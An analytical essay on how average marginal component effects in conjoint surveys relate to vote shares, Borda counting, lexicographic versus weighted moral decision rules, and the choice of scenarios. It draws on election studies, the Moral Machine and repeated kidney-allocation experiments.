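| Share of voters | What they go by, in order | Effect of A on their choices |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | Having A, having B, having C | +0.5 |
| 40% | Having C, having B, lacking A | −0.125 |
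| 30% | Lacking C, having B, lacking A | −0.125 |

The AMCE of A is 0.3 × 0.5 − 0.7 × 0.125, or about +0.06. Seventy per cent of these voters favour candidates without A, yet having A adds about six percentage points to a candidate's expected share of the vote. If all combinations of the other attributes are equally likely, a candidate with A also defeats an opponent without it in 62.5% of elections, because the voters who go by A vote together while the others often split over C. A forecast based only on the majority's preference about A would get most of these elections wrong.

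The AMCE is not always a good guide to who wins elections either. In the five-voter example from the previous section, men won three of their four elections against women, yet the AMCE for being male was negative. Bansak and colleagues treat the probability of winning as a separate quantity. They warn researchers not to infer it, or the share of voters who favour a level, from an AMCE.

### The effect on vote shares

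Bansak and colleagues define a target election by the distributions of possible candidates and possible voters. If a survey draws its profiles and respondents at random from these distributions, the probability that a respondent chooses a profile equals that candidate's expected vote share, so the AMCE is the difference that an attribute makes to that share. For example, an AMCE of −0.02 for men against women means that a randomly drawn man would on average receive two percentage points less of the vote than a randomly drawn woman.

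This result follows almost directly from the definitions, so it holds whatever preferences voters have. It also holds for any system of turning votes into seats, and for elections with more than two candidates if the survey shows that many profiles at a time.

To find out whether election scholars care about vote shares, Bansak and colleagues reviewed articles that four political science journals published between 2015 and 2019. Their supplementary materials describe the selection. They found 279 articles on voting, of which 111 estimated the effect of a candidate's or party's characteristics on an electoral outcome. They then removed articles that did not study vote choice and articles that used a conjoint design, leaving 82. In 87% of these, a key outcome was the vote share or its individual counterpart, the probability that a person supports a candidate or party.

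The review is good evidence about election research in general, but it excludes conjoint surveys, so it cannot show what researchers hope to learn from them. Ganter (2021), in *Identification of Preferences in Forced-Choice Conjoint Experiments*, points out that researchers can use these surveys either to uncover respondents' preferences or to estimate how an attribute affects which profile respondents select. The vote-share result is a strong argument for using the AMCE to study selection, but a much weaker one for using it to study preferences. Imai regards this as the only real disagreement between the two sides and leaves researchers to judge which quantity is more appropriate for each application.

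### A preference that decides nothing

Bansak and colleagues illustrate their point with candidates' handedness. Suppose voters prefer a candidate with the same dominant hand as their own, all else being equal. Since most people are right-handed, the majority in favour of right-handed candidates might be larger than the majority for any age, level of experience or policy. Yet handedness would affect hardly any votes, because candidates always differ in something voters care about more.

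Suppose that candidates have eight attributes with two equally likely levels each. Suppose also that 90% of voters prefer right-handed candidates, the other 10% prefer left-handed ones, and everyone uses handedness only to break ties. The formulas from the previous section then give an AMCE for being right-handed of (0.9 − 0.1)/256, or about 0.003, which is about 0.3 percentage points of the vote.

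As the previous section showed, a near-zero AMCE can also hide opposing preferences, so it does not prove that an attribute doesn't matter to respondents. *Using Machine Learning to Test Causal Hypotheses in Conjoint Analysis* (2022) cautions that researchers often draw that conclusion anyway. It describes a well-known survey about immigrants in which the overall AMCEs suggested that country of origin made little difference, although respondents who strongly favoured their own group judged immigrants from some countries differently than other respondents did.

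### When nobody is elected

Bansak and colleagues note that the AMCE also identifies an attribute's average effect on choices outside elections, in other decisions with many attributes. It is harder to say why that average is of interest in those cases, because vote shares matter outside the survey and the share of respondents who choose a profile may not.

Some surveys without candidates have a counterpart to the vote. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) is a conjoint study of job seekers, who decide for themselves where to apply outside the survey, so an effect on their choices could forecast something employers would notice. The study also states that its AMCEs are not majority preferences and can differ from them in sign. For *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 14,239 respondents each compared nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI.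 A government could put such a proposal to a referendum, and the average would then forecast votes. The study interprets differences between marginal means, such as the one between safety and innovation, as the direction and magnitude of preferences, but such averages cannot separate the two.

Survey respondents do not vote on accidents or choose between them in real life. The closest equivalent to a vote share is the share of respondents who would agree with what a machine did in a randomly drawn dilemma. In the Moral Machine's age dilemmas, a car that always spared the younger side would have matched 74.5% of respondents' decisions. A manufacturer could use such a figure to predict public reactions to its cars' behaviour, as long as the survey's dilemmas resembled real ones and its respondents resembled the public.

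A machine needs a general rule, however, and the rule that people agree with most often on average need not be the one that most of them would adopt. The passenger example from the previous section, in which three respondents put age first and then favour passengers while two put pedestrians first, illustrates this. Suppose again that passengers always face pedestrians, in four equally likely dilemmas. The table shows in how many of the four each rule would match the respondents' choices.

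| Rule for the machine | Matches for each of the three | Matches for each of the two | Average agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always spare passengers | 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 45% |
| Always spare pedestrians | 1 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 55% |
| Spare the young; if ages are equal, spare pedestrians | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 60% |
| Spare the young; if ages are equal, spare passengers | 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 70% |

The rule "always spare pedestrians" has higher average agreement with respondents' choices than "always spare passengers", in line with the negative AMCE for passengers. But if each respondent voted for the rule that matched more of their own choices, the passenger rule would win by 3 votes to 2. The pedestrian rule has the higher average because two respondents always spared pedestrians, while the other three spared passengers only most of the time.

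The best rule in the table, by either standard, uses both attributes. Its average agreement is 70%, and three of the five respondents would vote for it over any of the others. The AMCEs are 0.40 for the young and 0.05 for pedestrians, which suggests a different rule that puts age first and spares pedestrians when the ages are equal. Average agreement with that rule is only 60%.

This comparison assumes that people judge a rule by how often it matches their own choices. They might also care whether the rule is fair or predictable, and their choices in individual dilemmas would not show this.

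Machines also differ from candidates in that designers can write a separate instruction for each kind of case. Voters have to accept or reject a candidate as a whole, so a mild preference about one attribute gives way to stronger ones. A designer can let a mild preference decide every case where the stronger ones are tied. Suppose nearly everyone thinks a car should take the path that causes less property damage when the danger to people is the same on both. In a survey where almost every dilemma sets some lives against others, the AMCE of property damage would be close to zero, like that of handedness. Yet following the preference would satisfy nearly everyone whenever the danger was equal, and designers must tell the car to do something in those cases.

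### How the other attributes set the intensity

Intensity depends on which attributes the survey includes, because it is a matter of which attribute decides the choice when several conflict. The table shows the AMCE of being a passenger rather than a pedestrian for the same five respondents in five surveys. All levels of an attribute are equally likely, and a profile can be paired with an identical one. Respondents assume that people do not differ in any attribute the survey leaves out.

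| What else the survey varies | Effect on each of the three | Effect on each of the two | AMCE of passengers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | +0.50 | −0.50 | +0.10 |
| Age, with two levels | +0.25 | −0.50 | −0.05 |
| Age, with three levels | +0.17 | −0.50 | −0.10 |
| Age, and a traffic signal that the three put first and the two put last | +0.125 | −0.50 | −0.125 |
| Age, and a traffic signal that all five put first | +0.125 | −0.25 | −0.025 |

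Deleting age from the original survey changes the AMCE from −0.05 to +0.10. The three respondents who put age first had used passenger status only to break ties in age. Without age, it decides every choice they make between a passenger and a pedestrian, so their measured intensity doubles.

If the three respondents always prefer the younger person, however small the difference, dividing age into three levels instead of two doubles the size of the negative effect, because ties in age become rarer. Designers might choose the number of levels for convenience, without thinking of it as a decision about passengers.

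Election researchers can find out what voters learn about real candidates and include those attributes, and Bansak and colleagues recommend designing the survey to reflect the election of interest. In moral surveys, choosing the attributes can itself be a moral question. A designer who believes that social status should never affect a car's decisions has good reason to leave it out, but leaving it out makes the other attributes more decisive for respondents who would have chosen by status first. The effects of those attributes then depend partly on the designer's view of what should count.

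### Arguments for and against Borda counting

Because AMCEs are differences in average Borda scores, the long debate about Borda's rule in social choice theory is also relevant to them. This field studies how to combine individual rankings into a collective one. Its best-known result is the impossibility theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in the early 1950s. Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no method of combining rankings can meet four conditions. The method must work for any set of individual rankings. If everyone prefers one option to another, the collective ranking must too. No single person may always get their way. The collective ranking of two options must depend only on how individuals rank those two, a condition known as the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

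The Borda count breaks the independence condition. Maskin (2024) shows this in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition* with three options, x, y and z, which get three points for each first place, two for each second and one for each third.

| | Ranking of 45 voters | Ranking of 55 voters | Points for x | Points for y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First case | x, z, y | y, x, z | 245 | 210 |
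| Second case | x, y, z | y, x, z | 245 | 255 |

In both cases, 55 of the 100 voters prefer y to x. But the Borda count puts x ahead in the first case and y ahead in the second. The cases differ only in where 45 voters place z.

Maskin argues that Arrow's condition is too strict. Its main justification is that it prevents one candidate from spoiling an election for another, and he thinks a weaker condition would be enough to do that. In his example, based on the 2016 Republican primaries, 40% of voters rank Trump above Kasich above Rubio, 25% rank Rubio above Kasich above Trump, and 35% rank Kasich above Trump above Rubio. If the candidate with the most first places wins, Trump wins with 40%, although 60% prefer Kasich to him, because Rubio's voters would otherwise have put Kasich first. The Borda count gives Kasich 235 points per 100 voters and Trump 215, so Kasich wins even with Rubio in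 the race.

He also argues that the position of z is relevant. An observer who knows only how a person ranks three options should expect a larger difference in value between x and y if the person ranks z between them than if z is above or below both. For example, if the three values were random numbers between 0 and 1, the expected gap between the highest and the lowest would be a half, while the gap between neighbours would be a quarter. Maskin's weaker condition therefore lets the social ranking of x and y depend on how many options each person places between them, as well as on which of the two each person prefers.

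With this condition in place of Arrow's, Maskin proves that the Borda count is the only method that also meets several modest requirements. The method must treat all voters alike and all options alike. It must respond when an option rises in people's rankings, and tiny changes in the electorate must not cause sudden reversals. If separate groups arrive at the same strict ranking, its top option must also come first when the groups combine. Maskin also describes a rule for three options, different from the Borda count, that meets every requirement except the last. *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions* (Gendler, 2024) also studies the weaker condition.

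Borda counting has two further advantages. It always produces a ranking, whereas majorities can prefer x to y, y to z and z to x. It also never gives first place to an option that would lose a majority vote against each of the others, because such an option wins fewer than half the votes in every pairwise contest and so scores below average.

Some of this support weakens in a conjoint survey. Maskin treats a candidate who does not run as one whom all voters rank last, and such a candidate does not affect the Borda comparison of the others. By contrast, an additional attribute divides every existing profile into several versions and places many of them in the middle of people's rankings, where they do affect the comparison. Maskin's observer also knows nothing about the options in advance, whereas survey designers choose the attributes that determine how many profiles can lie between any two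 others.

A more basic objection concerns comparisons between people. The two respondents who put pedestrians first would spare an old pedestrian rather than a young passenger, so the difference between pedestrian and passenger matters more to them than age. The three who put age first show the opposite. Neither set of answers shows whether the two care more about pedestrians than the three care about passengers, yet the AMCE gives each of the two twice as much influence on that question. Maskin acknowledges that the Borda count involves such comparisons. If one person ranks x two places above y, two people who rank y one place above x exactly cancel that preference. He replies that this weighting is not an assumption but a consequence of his requirements taken together, and that nobody knows how to measure strength of preference directly. Offering people a choice between two options can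 test which they rank higher, but no comparable experiment shows how much more they value it.

Ranks can also be a poor substitute for intensity when better information is available. *Efficient allocation with ordinal preference intensities* (2020) compares allocating goods to maximise total Borda scores with allocating them using people's own ordering of how strong their preferences are. The two methods selected exactly the same allocations in two-thirds of the smallest problems, of size three, but in only 16.8% of problems of size five. In 23.4% of the size-five problems, they had no allocation in common. The cases were artificial and mostly generated at random, so the figures do not show how often the methods would disagree about real moral dilemmas.

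Borda counting gives more weight to stronger preferences, so respondents can gain influence by exaggerating. If the three respondents who favour passengers pretended to put passengers ahead of age, each would contribute +0.50 to the AMCE of passengers instead of +0.25, raising the AMCE from −0.05 to +0.10. Visitors to an anonymous website have little reason to do this, but they might if they expected manufacturers to follow the results.

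The requirement to treat all options alike is less natural in ethics than in elections. Maskin notes that it does not suit every decision, because some procedures favor the status quo, and that versions of the Borda count that give certain options extra points still meet his other requirements. Someone who believes that cars must not choose victims by social status, however many people would like them to, rejects equal treatment of options, so Maskin's theorem gives that person no reason to prefer the plain Borda count.

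## When people follow rules and the average looks like a set of weights

The Moral Machine's nine effects do not by themselves show how much importance people give to each consideration when they balance one against another, although they look like such weights. People who never balance anything can produce similar figures, and so can a population in which each person cares about only one consideration.

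### One ranking, two ways to reach it

Suppose a survey describes each person by three attributes, A, B and C, which the person either has or lacks, with all eight combinations equally likely. One respondent follows a lexicographic rule, like the voters in the previous section who went by A first, then B, then C. She looks at the next attribute only to break a tie. Her AMCEs for A, B and C are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125.

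Another respondent weighs the attributes, giving 4 points for A, 2 for B and 1 for C, and spares the person with the higher total. B and C add up to only 3 points, so they never outweigh A. The totals for the eight combinations run from 7 down to 0 in the same order as the rule-follower's ranking, so the two respondents make the same choices and have the same AMCEs. His AMCEs happen to be in the same ratio as his points, but someone who gave 100, 10 and 1 points would have the same AMCEs. When every attribute is either present or absent, the AMCEs are the same for any weights that make each attribute worth more than all the less important ones combined.

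The two respondents can choose differently when the other attributes add up to more than the 4 points he gives A. Suppose the survey adds a fourth attribute, D, which she ranks between B and C and for which he gives 1.5 points. If one person has only A and another has B, C and D, she spares the one with A, and he spares the other by 4.5 points to 4. This difference hardly changes the AMCEs. His AMCE for A falls from 0.5 to 0.484, because only one random pair in 128 has A alone on one side and the other three attributes on the other. About nine in ten respondents who answered 15 pairs would never see that choice.

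A rule and a set of weights can lead to different choices more often when attributes have many levels. If B is the number of lives at stake and each life adds 2 points, three extra lives outweigh A. A respondent who puts A first by a lexicographic rule would still choose the option with A, however many more lives the other option would save.

These tests are better at ruling out a lexicographic rule than at confirming one. A respondent who gives up A for enough of something else has broken the rule. One who never gives up A may be following it, or may be weighing the attributes and valuing A more than anything the survey offered in exchange. The Moral Machine seldom offered this kind of trade-off between age and the number of people saved.

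### A population of single-issue respondents

Averaging over many people raises a further difficulty. Suppose 50% of respondents look only at attribute A, 30% only at B and 20% only at C. Each spares the person who has the attribute they care about, and tosses a coin if both people have it or neither does. Each attribute then has an effect of 0.5 among the respondents who look at it and no effect among the rest, so the AMCEs are 0.25 for A, 0.15 for B and 0.10 for C.

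Now imagine a population of identical weighers. Each takes all three attributes into account but chooses with some randomness, sparing the first of two people with probability

0.5 + 0.25ΔA + 0.15ΔB + 0.10ΔC

where ΔA is 1 if only the first person has A, −1 if only the second has it, and 0 otherwise, and likewise for ΔB and ΔC. These weighers produce the same share of choices as the single-issue respondents in every possible pair. The table shows how the single-issue respondents reach their totals in five of them.

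| First person has | Second person has | Support from those who follow A | Support from those who follow B | Support from those who follow C | Share sparing the first person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Nothing | 50% | 15% | 10% | 75% |
| A | B | 50% | 0% | 10% | 60% |
| A | C | 50% | 15% | 0% | 65% |
| B | C | 25% | 30% | 0% | 55% |
| A | B and C | 50% | 0% | 0% | 50% |

The shares agree in every pair, so everything researchers can calculate from them also agrees, including the AMCEs, the marginal means and any interactions between attributes.

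The AMCEs of B and C add up to that of A, and the last row shows that respondents split evenly when a person with A faces a person with both B and C. Among the identical weighers, this reflects a real exchange rate, because each of them is undecided between the two people. In the single-issue population, the split is even because half always spare the person with A and the other half always spare the person with B and C. No amount of one attribute would compensate anyone in that population for the loss of another.

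### Several answers from the same person

Asking the same question twice distinguishes these two populations. Suppose one person has A, the other has B, and they are alike on C. In the single-issue population, the 50% who follow A and the 30% who follow B give the same answer both times. The 20% who follow C toss a coin each time, so half of them repeat their answer, and 80% + 10% = 90% of respondents give the same answer twice. In the population of identical weighers, each respondent spares the person with A with probability 0.6, so 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% give the same answer twice.

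| Answers to the same question asked twice | Single-issue respondents | Identical weighers |
|---|---|---|
| Spare the person with A both times | 55% | 36% |
| Spare the person with B both times | 35% | 16% |
| One answer of each kind | 10% | 48% |
| Same answer twice | 90% | 52% |

Asking the same person different questions can also help tell single-issue respondents from identical weighers. Among single-issue respondents who spare a person with A over one with B, 83% would also spare a person with A over one with C. Among identical weighers, 65% would do so, whatever they chose before.

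A high rate of repetition does not prove that people follow rules, however, because people who weigh attributes would also repeat their answers if each person had their own fixed weights. Repetition shows that people differ from one another in lasting ways. To find out whether a person makes trade-offs, researchers still need questions in which several other attributes together favor the option that the first attribute counts against.

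A low rate of repetition does not prove that people weigh, either. Suppose each respondent picks a rule at random for every question, following A half the time, B 30% of the time and C 20% of the time. They would choose with exactly the same probabilities as identical weighers and repeat an answer 52% of the time. No number of such choices would be enough to tell the two groups apart. If people instead kept a rule for a while before changing it, they would repeat their answers more often within a session than a week later, whereas identical weighers would repeat them equally often over any interval.

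### Individual weights from Moral Machine answers

*A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) uses the several answers that most Moral Machine visitors gave to estimate a set of weights for each person. Its model describes the people in a dilemma by 18 features, such as being old or being a doctor. It multiplies each feature by the respondent's weight for it, adds up the results for each outcome, and turns the difference into a probability of swerving. Eight answers from one person cannot determine 18 weights, so the model also assumes that the weights of people in the same group follow a bell-shaped distribution around a group average, and it uses that average to help estimate the weights that a person's own answers leave uncertain.

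To test it, Kim and colleagues took the first session of 10,000 visitors, fitted models to samples of 4 to 128 of them using each person's first eight answers, and predicted the other five. Two rival models gave everybody the same weights, one for types of character and the other for features, and a third estimated each person's weights without reference to the group. They report that individual weights predicted the answers better than shared ones. This is some evidence that visitors differed in ways that lasted at least for a session.

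The model comparison is not evidence that respondents weighed the features, because all four models add up weights and so the comparison could not have favoured a rule. The bell-shaped distribution would also misdescribe a population of people who each decide on a single issue. They would form separate clusters, each with a large weight on one feature and none on the others. A model that expects most people to lie near the average would pull its estimates towards moderate weights that none of them has.

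Kim and colleagues offer response times as further support. The 1,727 American visitors, who made 22,451 judgements, took longer over dilemmas in which the model's prediction was closer to even, as one would expect if they were comparing totals. But a person who goes down a list of attributes in order would also take longer when the first few are tied, and fitted weights would tend to rate those dilemmas as close. *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* (2019), which also draws on the Moral Machine data, raises the question of which rules people invoke and how those rules interact when they conflict, while describing the goal as a model of how people trade off different moral factors.

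### The same kidney patients, ten times over

The best evidence from repeated answers concerns a different dilemma, in which two patients need a kidney and only one is available. The main studies come from collaborators centred on Duke University. In Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, members of the public chose between pairs of hypothetical patients in up to ten sessions of 60 pairs each over two weeks. The larger of the two experiments described patients by the years of life they would gain, their elderly dependents, their years on the waiting list, their working hours after the transplant and their obesity. Six pairs came back twice in every session, with the patients and features reordered to make the pairs harder to recognise.

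Boerstler and colleagues measured how often each person gave their own most frequent answer to a repeated pair. This share cannot fall below 50%. Among the 52 participants who had answered at least 300 questions, it averaged over 99% for the three pairs in which nearly every feature favoured the same patient, and 86% to 88% for the three pairs with real conflicts. In a smaller experiment with 19 participants and four features, it averaged 90% to 95% for the conflicting pairs.

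One of the conflicting pairs directly tests the idea that participants are identical weighers. One patient stood to gain 20 years of life and the other only 10, but the second had waited longer and supported an elderly relative. The second patient received 52.9% of all answers. If every participant had chosen that patient at random with a probability of 0.529, each would have given their own most frequent answer only about 59% of the time, on average, over 20 repetitions. Participants actually did so 86% of the time. The near-even split therefore came mostly from disagreement between participants rather than individual indecision.

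Only 5 of the 52 participants, though, gave the same answer every time to all six repeated pairs, as a flawless rule-follower would. Someone who always goes by waiting time should not waver when the other patient has more years to gain, yet participants were much less consistent when features conflicted. To see whether close calls explained this, Boerstler and colleagues estimated each person's weights from all their choices and calculated the gap between the two patients' totals. In the conflicting pairs, people with larger gaps were more consistent, with a rank correlation of 0.54. Participants also took longer when they departed from their usual choice, for example averaging 13.7 seconds rather than 9.1 in the pair described above.

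This pattern fits people who weigh the features and whose judgement varies a little from day to day. It also fits people who switch between rules, because different rules give different answers only when the features conflict. Someone who nearly always uses one rule will have both a large estimated gap and steady answers.

Boerstler and colleagues also show that a person who follows one fixed rule can look inconsistent when researchers describe the rule by weights estimated from 60 answers. They invented a chooser who applies a strict lexicographic rule: the patient who has waited longer gets the kidney, ties go to the one with more elderly dependents, and the remaining ties go by years gained, then obesity, then working hours. They fitted a separate logistic regression, a standard model that adds up weights, to this chooser's answers in each session, and then compared the models' predictions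 for all possible pairs. The models agreed on only 89% of pairs, although the rule never changed. For real participants, models from different sessions agreed on 83% of pairs, and models of two different people agreed on 78%. Because 83% is lower than 89%, Boerstler and colleagues concluded that participants changed how they decided between sessions.

### People who simplify as they go

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) later repeated the exercise with more people in *Moral Change or Noise?*, recruiting 1,410 participants and analysing the 404 who gave valid answers in at least three sessions. Each patient had eight features, including child dependents, past violent crimes, alcohol consumption and the chance that the body would reject the kidney. Six pairs again appeared twice per session. In two of them, one feature favoured one patient and the other seven favoured the other patient.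 In another two, two features favoured each patient and the rest were equal. In the last two, four features favoured each patient.

On average, participants departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair, and more often when the features were more evenly balanced. People whose choices seemed to draw on more features were also less steady. Keswani and colleagues divided participants at the median on how consistently they answered the repeated pairs and on how similar their fitted models were from one session to the next. The largest groups were the 147 people who were steady on both measures and the 153 who were unsteady on both.

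The people with steady answers, about half of the 404, tended to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on and to give more influence to the one that mattered most to them. This moved them some way from weighing many features towards following one. Keswani and colleagues suggest that participants may have grown tired and looked only at what they cared about most, or may have worked out what they thought by making the choices. The choices alone cannot show which happened. Either way, whether someone seems to weigh features or follow a rule may depend on how many questions they have already answered, and a survey of 15 pairs records only their early choices.

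The 153 people who were unsteady on both measures changed how much importance they gave each feature considerably between sessions. Across the whole sample, the models for two sessions agreed slightly less the further apart the sessions were, with a rank correlation of −0.12. This decline would not appear if everyone used the same constant weights. It may reflect slow changes in what people attend to, but the correlation is weak.

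### When models of rules and models of weights predict equally well

Researchers often choose between theories of decision-making by how well they predict choices, but in moral dilemmas this has settled little so far. In *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025) used the kidney choices from Boerstler and colleagues' two experiments to fit a range of models to each participant separately. Their own model transforms each feature and then adds up the results, so it can, for instance, treat one dependent and three dependents as the same. They trained each model on 70% of a person's answers and predicted the remaining 30%. They also invented five decision-makers who used simple rules that people had described in interviews, such as counting the features that favour each patient or ignoring waiting times below six years.

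| Model | Smaller kidney experiment | Larger kidney experiment | Invented rule-users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression (adds up weights) | 90% | 89% | 85% |
| Decision tree (a series of if-then questions) | 83% | 79% | 82% |
| Transforms each feature, then adds up | 90% | 90% | 89% |

The differences between logistic regression and the model with transformed features are too small to say which better describes real participants. In the last column, logistic regression predicted 85% of the choices of invented participants who used thresholds and counts, so a good fit does not show that a person multiplies features by weights. The decision tree's poor result is not evidence that people don't use rules, because the tree also did worse than logistic regression on these invented participants.

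Cousins and colleagues mention the rule of choosing by the most prominent feature that differs, but they did not test a strictly lexicographic model. Their preferred model still adds up contributions from several features, so it describes someone who weighs features but reads the information in an unusual way.

Individual participants' results are more revealing than the averages. In the model with transformed features, one participant's choices depended heavily on whether a patient had any dependents and little on how many. Years of life gained mattered only for patients with no dependents. The model predicted 78% of this person's choices and logistic regression 76%, so they were almost equally accurate, but they describe different moral views. An AMCE for years of life would average the cases where this person cared about it with those where it made no difference.

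### How people explain their choices

When we can't tell from people's choices how they decided, we can ask them to describe their method. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 Americans about kidney allocation and asked them to reason aloud about three pairs of patients. When the choice was hard, eight of the 20 settled it by a single important feature. Four gave points to each patient and compared the totals. Others had no clear method, or wanted more information before deciding.

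Some descriptions come close to a lexicographic rule. One interviewee put years of life gained first and considered dependents only if the two patients were close on that. But the same person was also one of the four who used points. Another interviewee said that a long wait should normally count, but that a patient with one year to live must come before someone who has waited ten. This person was willing to trade off the two considerations, or at least to let one rule override another.

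At the end, the interviewers described five methods and asked how well each matched the interviewee's own. Most interviewees rated if-then rules and priority weights highest, and many chose weights as the best match. Those who chose weights could give only an order of importance, not exact weights, and a lexicographic chooser could have given the same kind of answer. Interviewees also tended to confuse how they had decided with how they thought a hospital should decide. Because the study relied on such self-reports from 20 people, it shows that both methods occur but not how common they are.

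Half of the interviewees treated a feature as important only past some threshold, or transformed it in another way. Some ignored small differences in waiting time, and others saw one dependent and two as the same. Such thresholds can also produce averages that look like gradual trade-offs. Suppose five equal groups of respondents ignore differences in years gained below 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25 years respectively. Respondents choose at random when they ignore the difference, and otherwise always choose the patient who would gain more years. If two patients differ only in years gained, the one who would gain more is chosen 60% of the time when the difference is 5 years, 70% at 10, 80% at 15, 90% at 20 and 100% at 25. The average rises in a straight line, as if each extra year had a constant value, although each respondent switches from choosing at random to always choosing that patient at a single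 threshold.

### Rules that ignore small differences

Psychologists use the term "lexicographic semiorder" for rules like the interviewee's, in which the number of dependents decides only when the years gained are close. Unlike a strict lexicographic rule, a semiorder can make a person's choices circular. Suppose the person treats differences of less than five years as close. Patient A has no dependents and would gain 20 years, patient B has one dependent and would gain 17, and patient C has two dependents and would gain 14. The person chooses B over A and C over B because the patient chosen has more dependents, but A over C because six years is too large a difference to ignore. The survey would still yield an AMCE, even though no set of weights can produce this circle and the person has no ranking of all the patients from which to calculate Borda scores.

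Researchers have tested semiorders most thoroughly on choices about money. In *Testing transitivity of preferences using linked designs*, Birnbaum and Bahra (2012) asked 136 people across three experiments to choose repeatedly between gambles that varied in the higher prize, the lower prize and the chance of winning the higher one. The gambles formed linked sets, so the thresholds a person revealed in one set predicted where their choices in another should be circular. Only one of the 136 made circular choices in two sets that a single semiorder could explain.

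Their last two experiments included a second test, which varied a feature that the two gambles shared. A person who follows a semiorder skips any feature on which the options tie, so changing its common level should never alter the choice. Most participants did change their choices, including the one whose circles had fitted the rule, and Birnbaum and Bahra rejected semiorders for nearly everyone. The changes also count against simple addition, because points that both options earn cancel out. This is unsurprising for gambles, since the chance of winning affects how much the size of the prize matters. One feature can also affect how much another matters in moral choices, as it did for the kidney participant who considered years of life only for patients without dependents.

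Most participants also changed their preferences systematically during the experiments. Birnbaum and Bahra therefore urge researchers to judge theories by each person's pattern of answers, not only by how often people choose each option. The single-issue population is an extreme case of the same problem, since its choice shares fit a theory that is false of every member.

Money gambles are a doubtful guide to moral dilemmas, where some people may treat one consideration as binding regardless of the others. The repeated survey by Keswani and colleagues already includes some of the questions needed to test this in moral choices. In some of its pairs, one feature favoured one patient and seven favoured the other, and 404 people answered each of these pairs at least six times. The survey used them to measure how consistently people answered. Among people who put that one feature first, a strict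 rule-follower would always choose the patient it favoured, while someone who weighs features would do so only if it outweighed the other seven combined.

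## Which scenarios, answer options and people the average covers

Whether respondents weigh considerations or follow rules, the AMCE depends on the distribution of scenarios, the permitted answers and the sample of people. Changing any of the three can change the figure even if nobody's moral views change. Researchers can correct some mismatches by giving certain answers more weight, but only if the survey collected the answers they need.

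### Scenarios that seldom happen

Most researchers generate every level of an attribute with equal probability. In *Improving the External Validity of Conjoint Analysis*, de la Cuesta, Egami and Imai (2022) reviewed political science articles from 2014 to 2018 and found that 88% randomised all their attributes uniformly. Fewer than 4% gave a theoretical reason for their choice in the main text. Under uniform randomisation, a far-fetched profile counts as much as a common one, which affects the AMCE whenever the effect of one attribute depends on the others.

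To measure how the mix of profiles changes the estimates, de la Cuesta and colleagues reanalysed a survey in which 1,583 respondents each judged ten pairs of political candidates, described by 13 attributes and running for either president or Congress. With uniform randomisation, being a woman lowered support for presidential candidates by 2.42 percentage points and made almost no difference for congressional candidates (−0.09). The researchers then estimated the effect for profiles that resembled members of the 115th US Congress. Being a woman lowered support for congressional candidates by 1.98 points when the profiles resembled Republican members and raised it by 5.69 points when they resembled Democratic members. The estimates for presidential candidates barely changed.

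These figures come from a simulation in which De la Cuesta and colleagues fitted a model to the original answers, treated it as the truth and simulated surveys with realistic profiles. When they used the model to reweight the original answers, the effect for candidates resembling Democratic members of Congress was similar, at 6.17 points, but the margins of error were much wider. The direction of the change is therefore better supported than its exact size.

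If no three attributes interact jointly, the change in an AMCE follows a simple formula:

change in AMCE = Σ over levels of the other attributes of (how much that level alters the effect) × (its share in the target distribution − its share in the survey)

The presidential figures hardly changed because the other attributes hardly altered the effect of gender. For congressional candidates, many small interactions between gender and other attributes added up. Military spending alone accounted for about 1.6 points of the rise among candidates like the Democratic members, mainly because those members' positions on it are far from evenly split. Party accounted for less than a fifth of the rise, so separate estimates for the two parties would not have been enough to find it.

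The same thing can happen with accidents. With the five respondents from the earlier example, passengers beat pedestrians by 3 votes to 2, except when old passengers face young pedestrians, when they lose 5 to 0. If such dilemmas make up a share m of the total, the AMCE of passengers is 0.2 − 1.2m, which is positive when m is below 1/6.

| Dilemmas drawn from | Pedestrians who are young | Passengers who are old | Share m | AMCE of passengers |
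|---|---|---|---|---|
| A uniform survey | 50% | 50% | 25% | −0.10 |
| A road past a school | 80% | 50% | 40% | −0.28 |
| A road past a retirement home | 20% | 50% | 10% | +0.08 |

All five people give the same answer to every dilemma in all three rows.

Election researchers can look up the members of Congress, but nobody has a similar list of real accident dilemmas. Awad and colleagues write that the frequency of these dilemmas is extremely hard to estimate, since drivers who die cannot report one and survivors may not have noticed one. They add that ethical guidelines do not depend on how often the dilemmas occur. This is true of a rule for a particular case, such as a child against an adult when all else is equal. But an AMCE averages over many kinds of case, so it depends on how common each kind is relative to the others, which is just as hard to estimate.

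Where no natural distribution exists, de la Cuesta and colleagues recommend calculating the AMCE under several plausible ones to see whether the result holds. The Moral Machine's data would allow this for the factors that the site varied, but reweighting cannot show how respondents would answer scenarios that the site never showed. Every scenario presented the characters' ages and statuses, and the deaths, as certain. Awad and colleagues call these assumptions technologically unrealistic but say that they needed them to keep the project manageable. A real car is more likely to face a choice such as a 30% risk to one person against a 10% risk to three others.

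### Attributes that compete for attention

Removing an attribute from a survey can reverse an AMCE even if every respondent keeps the same ranking, as the previous examples showed. Fu and Li (2025), in *Generalization Issues in Conjoint Experiment*, argue that the attributes shown also change how much people care about each one. In their model, the weights people give the attributes always sum to one, so putting more weight on one attribute leaves less for the others.

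A survey shows people fewer attributes than they would consider in real life, which can exaggerate the effects of those it shows. For example, if it describes candidates only by age and gender, respondents will think about age and gender. People also give more weight to whatever stands out in a particular choice, which can change the sign of an effect or how attributes rank in importance. Fu and Li tested the model's predictions on existing and new conjoint surveys, including the prediction that an effect shrinks or reverses as the number of attributes grows. They report consistent support, though they do not claim that attention and salience are the only causes.

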